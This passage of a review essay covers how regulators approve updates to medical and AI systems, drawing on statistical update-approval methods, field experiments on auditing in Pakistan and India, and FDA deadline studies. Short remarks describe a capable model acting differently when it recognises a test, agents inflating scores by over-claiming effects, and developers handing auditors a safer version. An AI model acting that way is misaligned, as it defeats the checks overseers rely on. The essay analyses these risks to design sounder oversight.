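If the window covered the product's whole life, though, the developer would never get any of its allowance back, and approvals would eventually almost stop. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that human experts could instead carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. This seems sensible, since a full review could also catch problems that the automatic policy does not measure.

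### When conditions change

These policies assume that an update that is better today will still be better next month. When Feng, Emerson and Simon made the ranking of the versions change over time, the count policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. The evidence for each new version was valid when it was collected but out of date by the time patients depended on that version.

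Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates. It also allows the system to abstain, which in a hospital could mean referring the patient to a doctor. It works as follows:

1. The method starts with several approval strategies, which range from always abstaining to approving every update immediately, and gives them equal weight.
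2. The developer proposes an update, and each strategy divides its own weight among the available versions and abstention.
3. The system combines these choices. It abstains in some cases and otherwise gives a weighted average of the versions' predictions.
4. Once the correct answers for a batch of cases are known, the method calculates each strategy's average loss, a penalty for poor predictions. Abstaining has a fixed penalty.
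5. The method multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and starts the next round.

λ sets how fast the weights change, and Feng's simulations used a value of about 1.6. At that rate, if two strategies started at 50% each and had losses of 0.1 and 0.3 each round, their weights would be 58% and 42% after one round, and 96% and 4% after ten.

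Feng proved that the expected average loss can't exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a margin chosen in advance. The proof requires that conditions change by no more than a known amount each round and that the labelled cases represent the patients the system will be used on. The guarantee covers the average over time, so losses can exceed the limit in some months. It is also weaker where abstaining carries a high penalty, as in a hospital with no doctor available to take over.

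In four simulations, a version of the method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. This was useful because no single strategy was always best. Repeated testing worked well in stable conditions but badly when conditions changed just after each approval.

Feng then tried the method on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston from 2009 to 2019. Every three months, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, and Feng's method gave about 0.08. A second test used Yelp reviews, with a model that predicted each review's star rating from its text. Without updates, the model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing did best this time, and Feng's method did nearly as well.

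On each dataset, a different simpler policy did slightly better than the method, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose. The method protects against choosing the wrong policy and, on this evidence, performs only slightly worse than the best one. The hospital data were a mild test, however, because the dates had been shifted at random within a year to protect patients' privacy, which blurred any sudden changes.

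### Using the same test data again

Good test data are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse them for every update. But the developer may then learn from each result what scores well on those data. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated a developer that tried to exploit this. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were worse. The developer learned only whether each update had passed, and whenever one did, it changed the model further in the same direction.

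With an ordinary test on the same 100 cases, the developer approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. By the end, a reviewer who saw only the test results would have believed that the model's AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Earlier remedies rounded the test scores or added random noise to them, so that the developer learned less. Feng, Pennello and colleagues object that these methods need far more test data than most medical developers have. They instead tell the developer only "approved" or "not approved", and correct for every way it might use the answers. The correction is large because each proposal may depend on all the earlier answers, so a series of 15 updates could involve any of 32,767 different models. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them would allow each test about a three-in-a-million chance of approving a bad update.

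The team reduced the correction in three ways. When an update passes, its share of the allowed error goes to later tests. The method can also account for the similarity between successive versions, since similar models tend to be right by chance on the same cases. Finally, the developer can write down in advance exactly how it would produce a series of hypothetical updates. The closer its real updates stay to this series, the smaller the correction. A developer with a pre-authorised change plan would already have written much of this down.

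In a simulation with 15 rounds of testing, 800 test cases and a developer that mostly proposed good updates, the equal division led to two approvals on average. The average rose to 4.5 with the method that passes on unused error, 5 with the one that allows for similarity, and 5.5 with the one that uses the hypothetical series. The final model's average AUROC was 0.80 with the hypothetical series and 0.75 with the equal division. The methods ranked in the same order when the team tested a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, but the differences were smaller.

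The secrecy is a drawback for hospitals, which would usually want to know how much better an update is, and for developers, who would want to know why an update failed. The developer could give hospitals more detail from a separate dataset that it never uses for approval.

### Testing AI agents that keep changing

AI agents now analyse data and draw conclusions from it, and developers often change the agents' models, instructions and tools. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies how to keep such an agent's false positive rate below a fixed limit. A single change of model can push the rate above that limit. The paper cites an agent with a target rate of 10%, whose estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 8% to 78% after a switch from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5.

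One method generates new test data for every update. The developer freezes the new version, then simulates datasets in which the correct conclusion is "no effect" and counts how often the agent finds an effect. The update goes ahead only if the highest plausible false-positive rate is below the limit in every scenario. The method also runs each version alongside the same fixed reference analysis, which can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed.

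To keep mistaken approvals rare over any number of updates, the method allows each test a smaller chance of error than the last, dividing the first test's allowance by the square of the update's number. In the published settings, the allowed chance of approving a bad version is about 0.24% for the first test and about 0.0024% for the tenth. Over an infinite series of updates, these chances add up to 0.4%, and the method reserves another 0.1% for errors in the reference analysis. Stricter tests need more data, but the amount remains feasible. For a version whose true rate is one percentage point below the limit, the paper's formula implies that about 24,000 simulated datasets per scenario are enough for the first update and 41,000 for the tenth.

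Sun and colleagues tried the method on two agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. One agent decided whether a test drug reached the bloodstream in the same way as an existing drug, and the other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Rule for approving updates | Drug agent: runs that exceeded 5% | Drug agent: highest rate | App agent: runs that exceeded 5% | App agent: highest rate |
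|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | up to 9.8% | 60% | 18.3% |
| Approve if the agent finds more real effects | 100% | up to 9.8% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Reuse one fixed benchmark | 20% | above 5% | 0% | below 5% |
| New data for each update | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.4% |

The second row shows the risk of releasing an update because it scores higher. An agent can find more real effects just by claiming effects more often, which raises its score on a test that measures only improvement. The fixed benchmark worked for the app agent because it happened to include the situations in which the bad updates failed, but it did not include them for the drug agent.

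The new method kept 82% of the attainable ability to detect real effects for the drug agent and 96% for the app agent. It also rejected few good updates. Of the 30 updates it rejected for the app agent, 28 were over the limit and the other two were just below it.

The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the developer simulates. In tests of 690 other scenarios for the drug agent, the approved versions stayed within 5% in at least 666, and the highest rate was 5.8%. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't tell a simulated study from a real one. This is a strong assumption for a capable model, which might behave more carefully if it recognised a test.

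If the agent relies on another company's model, the developer can keep using a fixed version of that model. Or the developer can limit the agent to a predefined list of analyses and test the worst case, in which the agent reports an effect whenever any analysis on the list finds one. If the worst case is acceptable, the underlying model can change without a new test.

### When errors are hard to detect

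All these methods depend on finding out, preferably soon, when the system was wrong. That is difficult even in medicine. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a blood test for cancer whose developer checks its results against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. If the developer updated the test every three months, it would release ten updates before it had complete results for the first. Doctors also differ in how they diagnose, and a positive result may change what they look for, so the developer may never learn the true answer.

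Updates to general-purpose models are even harder to check. Nobody can label every conversation with a chatbot as safe or harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Feng's method tracks a single measure of loss, but a chatbot needs many, such as accuracy, refusal of dangerous requests and a tendency to flatter. Adding measures makes approval harder, because a harmless update with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would have only a 36% chance of passing them all. The definition of harm may also change, and scores from different years would then no longer measure the same thing.

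A chatbot's developer could still use these methods for narrow risks, such as how often the model gives instructions for making a particular weapon. It could keep one old version as a permanent reference and write new test questions for each release. But these tests would provide little information about harms that nobody had thought to test for.

There is also little practical experience. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a review of monitoring and updating in healthcare, found that real updates to clinical prediction models had generally been improvised and made only once. The long series of updates in the studies in this section are almost all simulated. The review adds that it helps to find out why performance has changed before updating a model, because the problem may be in how the data are prepared instead.

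### Different versions for different patients

Even if every version passes its test, patients treated at different times or places may get different versions. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that this can harm care because doctors need to know how far to trust a system. A doctor who has learned that an alert is usually wrong may ignore it after an update has made it reliable. Consent is also a problem. Doctors don't normally tell patients which software informed their advice, but a patient having robotic surgery may need to know the risks, which could differ from those at the last visit or at another hospital. Some hospitals' copies may also stop improving while others get better, so their patients would be treated with a system that is in effect obsolete.

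Hatherley and Sparrow partly accept the reply that doctors already cope with variation, since they move between hospitals with different equipment and retrain as treatments change. But an AI system may change faster than doctors can learn, and there may be no one who can explain what has changed. Slower, scheduled releases would help, but they would also delay good updates.

Another reply is that identical treatment isn't always fair, because a locally trained copy can serve a minority that was neglected in the original data. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore see a trade-off between the interests of different groups, in which requiring one version everywhere would favour the majority.

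Feng's method makes the consent problem worse because it deliberately blends versions and changes the blend over time. Feng compares this with clinical trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. But unlike people in a trial, patients whose hospital has updated its software usually haven't agreed to take part.

A common minimum standard would partly answer the objection about fairness. Each hospital could train its own copy as long as the copy did no worse than a fixed reference version on local patients. But small hospitals would struggle to prove this. If the two versions were equally accurate overall but one was right and the other wrong in 10% of cases, a hospital would need about 6,000 labelled cases for an 80% chance of showing that its copy was no more than one percentage point less accurate.

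## Field experiments on local discretion and on who pays the checker

Economists have run three large field experiments on questions that the delegation models address only in theory. They randomly assigned approval or inspection rules to government purchasing offices in Pakistan in one experiment and to factories in India in the other two. None involved AI, but random assignment avoids a problem with ordinary comparisons. For example, if careful hospitals tend to demand more say over updates, comparing hospitals with and without that power would partly measure how careful they are.

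Researchers could run a similar trial with AI updates wherever many sites use the same system. A hospital group could let a random half of its hospitals install small updates without central approval, then compare errors between the two halves. A trial with the companies that build general-purpose models would be much harder because there are so few of them. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get a new rule. Even if all three did better than the other three, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing that result if the rule had no effect.

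### Purchasing officers in Pakistan

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment run with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. Each government office there has a procurement officer who buys its supplies, but the officer can't pay a seller until the Accountant General, a separate federal agency, has approved the paperwork. This is a form of prior approval, and the agency's influence comes mainly from its power to delay payment by asking for more documents. The agency has an office in every district, so the approvers were nearby, but they belonged to a different organisation from the procurement officers.

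The researchers randomly divided 688 offices into four groups, and 587 took part. Officers got more autonomy in 148 of these, the chance to earn bonuses in 150, and both in 153. The other 136 offices carried on as before.

Autonomy had two parts. Each officer received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or a tenth of the average budget) to spend without prior approval. Auditors could still examine this spending after the year ended. For all other purchases, the finance department sent out a fixed list of the documents the agency could demand. The bonuses depended on how a committee ranked the officers by value for money. The top 7.5% received two months' salary, and the bottom 25% received nothing.

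To compare prices fairly, the researchers looked at 25 simple goods, such as pens, printer paper and light bulbs. Officers recorded the details of each purchase, and researchers visited offices at random to check the records against the goods.

Autonomy lowered prices by 8–9%. Bonuses alone lowered them by no more than about 3%, which could easily have been chance, and adding bonuses to autonomy made no clear difference. Officers with more autonomy showed no sign of buying worse goods or different quantities, but they had little opportunity to, because their colleagues decided what to order.

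The effect of autonomy seems to have depended on the approver. An office in Punjab loses any money it has not spent by the end of June, so an approver who holds up purchases until then has a lot of power over the officer. Bandiera and colleagues therefore judged the approvers in each district by the share of purchases they had approved in June of the first year. Autonomy had no measurable effect on prices where this share was 22% or less, and lowered them by about 13% where it was higher. Bonuses showed the opposite pattern. They lowered prices by 6% to 11%, depending on the estimate, where approvers were reasonably prompt. They had no benefit where approvers held up about half of all purchases until June, because an officer can't do much to earn a bonus if somebody else is causing the high prices.

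Sellers charge more if they expect to wait for their money, but this can't explain the whole saving, because they would have had to charge interest of 242% a year. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement, and a smaller share of that time negotiating with the agency.

The average effect of autonomy is much better established than the difference between districts. Bandiera and colleagues had not planned to compare approvers when designing the trial, and they set the cut-offs of 22% and 48% where the differences became statistically significant. Both make a chance finding more likely. But they found a similar pattern, particularly for autonomy, when they instead judged approvers by what officers said about them in a survey.

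Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a model in which an approver reduces waste only if the approver has sufficiently better motives than the officer. If both are equally corrupt or lazy, a second person with a veto makes things worse, because each can add a bribe or a delay. They suggest relying more on checks after the purchase, when the checker can no longer block it. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column about the trial, likewise recommends more autonomy and rigorous audits afterwards.

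A medical regulator could copy this design fairly closely by letting hospitals adjust alert thresholds or install small repairs without prior approval, inspecting the records later, and publishing a complete list of the documents it may demand for larger updates. The trial suggests that this would help most where approvals are slow for reasons unrelated to safety.

But one dangerous update could outweigh the benefits of many good ones, whereas an average saving of 9% easily makes up for a few overpriced boxes of pens. Bandiera and colleagues checked whether autonomy had led to more scandalously high prices, and found that the highest prices had fallen too. However, this analysis stopped at the 95th percentile, and they had already removed the top and bottom 1% of prices, most of which were typing errors. Those limits are reasonable for stationery, but the worst 1% of AI updates could cause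 most of the harm.

The officers also had two advantages that many local operators lack. They already bought supplies for a living, and they could see at once whether a price was good. A small hospital may have neither the staff to test a new model nor enough cases to judge it quickly. A bad purchase also hurt only one office's budget. The harm from a badly chosen sepsis threshold mostly stays within one hospital too, but a robotaxi depot that installs a faulty update can endanger other people on the road. The trial therefore supports local discretion mainly for small, reversible updates at sites that can test them.

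### Inspectors in Gujarat

A regulator that lets sites or developers act first and checks them later has to decide which updates to check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied a similar choice with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the study by J-PAL, a research organisation that specialises in field experiments.

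The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, and it concentrated heavily on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In the experiment, the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, so its staff could not direct the extra visits to the plants they suspected.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group, which got the extra visits, were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. The average inspection also cost plants only about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, because random visits found fewer of the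 extreme cases that lead to expensive penalties.

In the 2018 version, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. They simulated this figure using the trial's results, because no group in the trial received extra inspections of the regulator's own choosing. It is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, although it fits the results of the random visits.

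The result is a reason not to judge a regulator by how many updates it inspects. Suppose developers release 1,000 updates, 50 of them seriously faulty, and the regulator can examine 100. A random sample would include about five of the faulty ones. A regulator three times as good as chance at picking out faulty updates would examine 15 of them and miss the other 35.

How well a regulator can target inspections depends on what it already knows. Gujarat's regulator had inspected many of these plants before and knew what they produced, but Duflo and colleagues concluded that its information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator of AI updates would usually have a shorter record, and a developer might look safe only because nobody had examined its updates closely. A sensible regulator would choose most inspections on suspicion and a small share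 at random, to show how many faults its own choices were missing.

Repeating a measurement is easier with software than with a chimney, provided the developer keeps a copy of each version. Finding enough inspectors is probably harder for AI, so it is more important not to waste their visits. The biggest difference is how far harm can spread. Gujarat's regulator could mostly ignore a fairly clean factory because it could do only limited damage. A general-purpose model's next update can reach millions of people even if the model has a good record, so a regulator could not safely leave its developer alone for a year.

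### Who pays the auditor

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat on a problem much closer to AI auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied private auditors who measured factories' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

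The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. In the control group, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233 came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
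- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the control group, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution. The table shows the results. The treatment figures are calculated from the paper's estimates.

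| Share of pollution readings | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 81%. Under the old system, 73% of the control group's audit readings for soot and dust fell just below the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass without attracting attention. They did this less under the new system, but 39% of its audit readings for soot and dust were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

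Of the 34 audit firms working in the second year, 15 had plants under both systems. Across the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new system. This is evidence that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at control plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants raised this estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of heavy pollution.

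The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. An honest audit changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it. Plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit faced the harshest actions, such as losing their electricity, more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit.

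The trial can't show which part mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can pocket the money, and auditors whom the plants can still replace gain from leniency, even if someone repeats a few of their measurements. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

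The new system cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, and the lower pollution was worth about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. Their measurements also covered only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them.

### Applying the audit reform to AI

Under many of the rules for AI updates, developers choose and pay their own checkers, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. This is how medical devices are assessed in the EU and how AI companies get external audits under the White House accord. A well-known AI company may care more about its auditor's reputation than a textile factory does, so the bias could be smaller. But Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation has not kept reporting reliable in the United States, even in markets dominated by a few well-known firms. Auditor qualifications,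 rotation and the threat of a ban were not enough in Gujarat, so similar rules for AI auditors would not remove the conflict of interest.

A regulator could copy the repeat measurements most easily for tests with a fixed set of questions. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the two checkers would have to compare failure rates rather than single answers. If an auditor reported one harmful answer in 100 and a second checker found three, the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if they found ten and 30 in 1,000. Both would need access to the same version of the chatbot, including its instructions and safeguards.

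The second check should also be unannounced. In Gujarat, plants knew the date of an audit and could run their filters harder that day, but they didn't know when the engineering colleges would come. An AI developer could similarly give its auditor a more cautious version of its system than the one it sells. The second checker could catch this by testing the public product through an ordinary customer account.

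Repeat checks work less well when the auditor's job is to search for unknown weaknesses. Two skilled, honest teams may find different ways around a model's safeguards. Linking pay to agreement could discourage an auditor from reporting an unusual danger that the second team might miss. For this kind of work, it would be better to pay a fixed fee and check whether the auditor ran the tests it described.

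Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 34 to 42 firms active each year and more wanting to join the new system than it could use. The engineering colleges provided a separate group of experts to check the auditors. A regulator could probably find enough people to audit narrow medical models, since many university hospitals know how to test such models. Finding auditors for general-purpose models would be harder, because the people who understand them best often work for a developer or hope to. Random assignment makes little difference if only two or three auditors are qualified, and a central fund can't guarantee independence if auditors expect their next job to come from the company they are auditing.

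An auditor may also need months to learn a complicated model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in settings like this. That would suit AI, as long as the developer could not end the appointment early or decide whether to renew it.

Rechecking one audit in five would be too little for the largest AI developers. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, a Gujarati audit team with 15 plants would have about a 4% chance of avoiding one. An auditor who examined four major updates a year for one AI developer would have a 41% chance of avoiding one that year. A false report about a chatbot could also harm far more people than one about a factory. A regulator should therefore arrange a second check of every major update to a widely used model, and keep random checks for products with many separate sites or many small updates.

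## Studies of regulators working to a deadline

An honest, well-paid checker can still miss a fault without enough time to look for it. Much of the evidence comes from drug approval, because in 1992 the US Congress gave the FDA target dates for its reviews. Researchers and FDA staff have since argued about whether the drugs the agency approves just before those dates are less safe.

### Fees in return for faster reviews

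Before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year was a bargain between the agency, the drug industry and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire staff and would review drugs to target times. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) reports that by 1997 the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, it had six months. A second law in 1997 gradually cut the standard target to ten months.

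The FDA could meet a deadline by approving an application, refusing it or asking the company for more evidence. The target allowed one application in ten to run late, and a late drug did not go on sale automatically. But the fees that paid the FDA's reviewers expired every five years unless Congress renewed them, so the agency risked losing that money if it missed its targets. Reviewers had less reason to hurry once a drug had missed its date, because it could no longer count towards the target.

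If the targets influenced the reviewers, approvals should have started to bunch just before the target date. The extra staff can't explain such a pattern, because more reviewers would speed up work in general without concentrating approvals in one particular month. Cutting the target from 12 months to ten allows a second test, since the bunch should have moved to just before the new date.

When the FDA's review target for standard drugs changed from 12 months to 10, approvals shifted from month 12 toward month 10. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the review times of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, given that it hadn't already done so. For standard drugs, the relative approval rate in month 12 fell from 11.7 under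 the 12-month target to 3.8 under the 10-month one, while the rate in month 10 rose from 0.4 to 7.8.

For priority drugs, the rate in month 6 was about 17 times as high after the 1992 law as before it, while the rate in month 4 only about doubled. (The paper's "before" and "after" figures for each month are reciprocals, so they represent a single comparison.) The drop after the deadline was less clear, since the rate was still about 11 times its pre-law level in month 7 and ten times in month 9. Missing the deadline therefore did not always send a drug to the back of the queue.

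### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

The before-and-after comparison shows that the targets changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. To test whether they also affected safety, researchers have mostly compared drugs approved under the same law at different points in the review, which is a weaker test than a before-and-after comparison.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn made the first such comparison in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They counted how many drugs later had severe safety problems, such as a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. They reported problems with 14% of the 97 drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline and 3% of the 216 others.

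The FDA rejected the study at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Its own database had different approval times. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quoted Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drug evaluation, who insisted that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". Three FDA staff members, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, then challenged the data in a letter to the journal.

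Carpenter admitted mistakes but replied that the FDA's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare reported the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, a threefold difference, down from nearly fivefold before the correction.

These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If just three of the 13 had actually been approved at some other time, the simple difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant, so a dispute over a few dates could change the result.

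The two sides may also have been using different deadlines. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date. In the corrected study, only 28% fell in the two-month window, probably because the researchers timed each drug from its first submission. When the FDA turns down an application, the company can resubmit it, and the second review has its own target date. The agency would count a drug approved at the end of its second review as on deadline, but the researchers would not.

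If so, the comparison group included drugs that the FDA had already sent back once and then reviewed again, often with more evidence. Sending doubtful applications back could then explain part of the difference in safety.

### More drugs and more outcomes

In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues also tracked what happened after approval to 337 drugs submitted since the 1992 law. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

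| Later event | Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling some form of the drug | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The estimate for withdrawals sounds the most alarming but is the least certain, because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis on smaller sets of drugs with similar measured characteristics. The results varied somewhat, but drugs approved near a deadline did not have significantly fewer problems in any of these checks.

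Researchers suspect that review deadlines do their harm in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults its outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. The label tells doctors what dose to give and who should not take the drug, so a rushed label can make even a sound drug dangerous. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among these drugs, those approved in the last two months before their deadline seemed to go before a committee less often than the rest, but the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. None of this evidence directly measures how much time reviewers spent on each drug.

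FDA staff disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in the data and argued that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. With their corrections, the link between deadlines and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

A later FDA study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997. Eleven later left the market for safety reasons and 30 received a black-box warning. RAPS reports that how close a drug's approval came to its target date predicted neither event. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It concludes that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had. However,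 it tested only information that is easy to quantify, which excludes the care that goes into a label.

Both sides had a reputation to defend, so evidence from a different team is useful. Healio (2017) reports that Downing and colleagues found 1.9 times as many safety events after approvals near a deadline as after other approvals, with a range of 1.2 to 3.1. Their estimate is smaller than the 2012 estimates for warnings and withdrawals.

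### Hard cases and hurried ones

A simple alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. The FDA would then approve the easy ones early, and the drugs left near the deadline would have caused more problems however long the reviewers had taken.

Some of the evidence fits this. In the study by Downing and colleagues, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as the others. Faster review is unlikely to have made these drugs safer, so they were probably easier cases. AJMC, a health-policy journal, describes a 2025 study by Doernberg and colleagues in which drugs that took more than 400 days to review needed their first safety action in about a sixth of the time.

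Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017) found in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* that shorter reviews of high-risk heart devices were associated with more reports of harm. The total length of a review is a poor measure of how careful it was, because length also depends on how difficult the product is to review.

A better test of the hard-case explanation is to compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved after it, which should be at least as difficult to review. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues did this in 2007 and found that the two groups had substantially different records after approval, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. But they did this analysis before the data were corrected. The drugs that missed the deadline also had more time for somebody to find and fix their problems, so a difference between the groups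 is what one would expect if time helps.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also hurry before dates that have no legal force. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied drug approvals in the US, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea from 1980 on. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. In the US, regulators approved about 45% more drugs in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

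Approvals also rose before holidays, but only where people celebrate them. The US had a surge in the week before Thanksgiving, and other countries did not. A surge before Lunar New Year appeared in the combined figures for China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the US or Europe. (The inclusion of Japan is odd, since it celebrates New Year on 1 January.)

No country in the study is known to judge its drug regulator by its output in a calendar year, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break. Reviewers may favour approvals because agencies and the press count the new drugs approved each year, while the harm from a bad approval can take years to appear.

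Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the US and the EU. The EU result was more robust than the US one after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for disease and year. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the US but only 8% more in the EU. The excess was also larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

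Hard cases are a less convincing explanation here, because a drug doesn't become harder to assess as Christmas approaches. Regulators could still save their hardest decisions for the end of the year, so Cohen and colleagues checked whether December's drugs differed from the rest. They were no more novel, and the effect remained after allowing for the disease, priority status and market size. Companies did not seem to be timing their applications to get a lenient December review either. Adverse effects were more common only among drugs actually approved in December, not among all those whose submission date made a decision due then.

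This is the best evidence that hurry itself affects safety, but it relies on adverse-effect reports. These record only a suspicion that a drug caused the harm, and people file more of them about drugs that are widely used or in the news.

The estimate of 1,400 deaths a year from rushed approvals has the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues multiplied 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, took 20% of the total as the excess, and multiplied that by 7.6%, the share of reports that involve a death. Other assumptions raised the figure to 9,000. Even the lower figure depends on counting every excess report of a death as a death that the rush caused.

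They propose two remedies. One is to spread approvals out, for example by limiting each month's approvals to twice the monthly average for the previous 11 months. In the US, where December has 15.1% of the year's approvals, the limit would be 15.4%, so it would change nothing in a typical year. In the other countries combined, where December has 21.1%, nearly a third of December's approvals would have to wait. A limit could also move the rush to the end of November.

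The other proposal is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a holiday or the end of the year would be reviewed again in early January before going on sale. This seems better, since it adds scrutiny to the decisions most likely to need it and delays the drugs by only a few weeks. It would work best if different people did the second review, because the original reviewers might just confirm their earlier decisions.

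### Patent examiners

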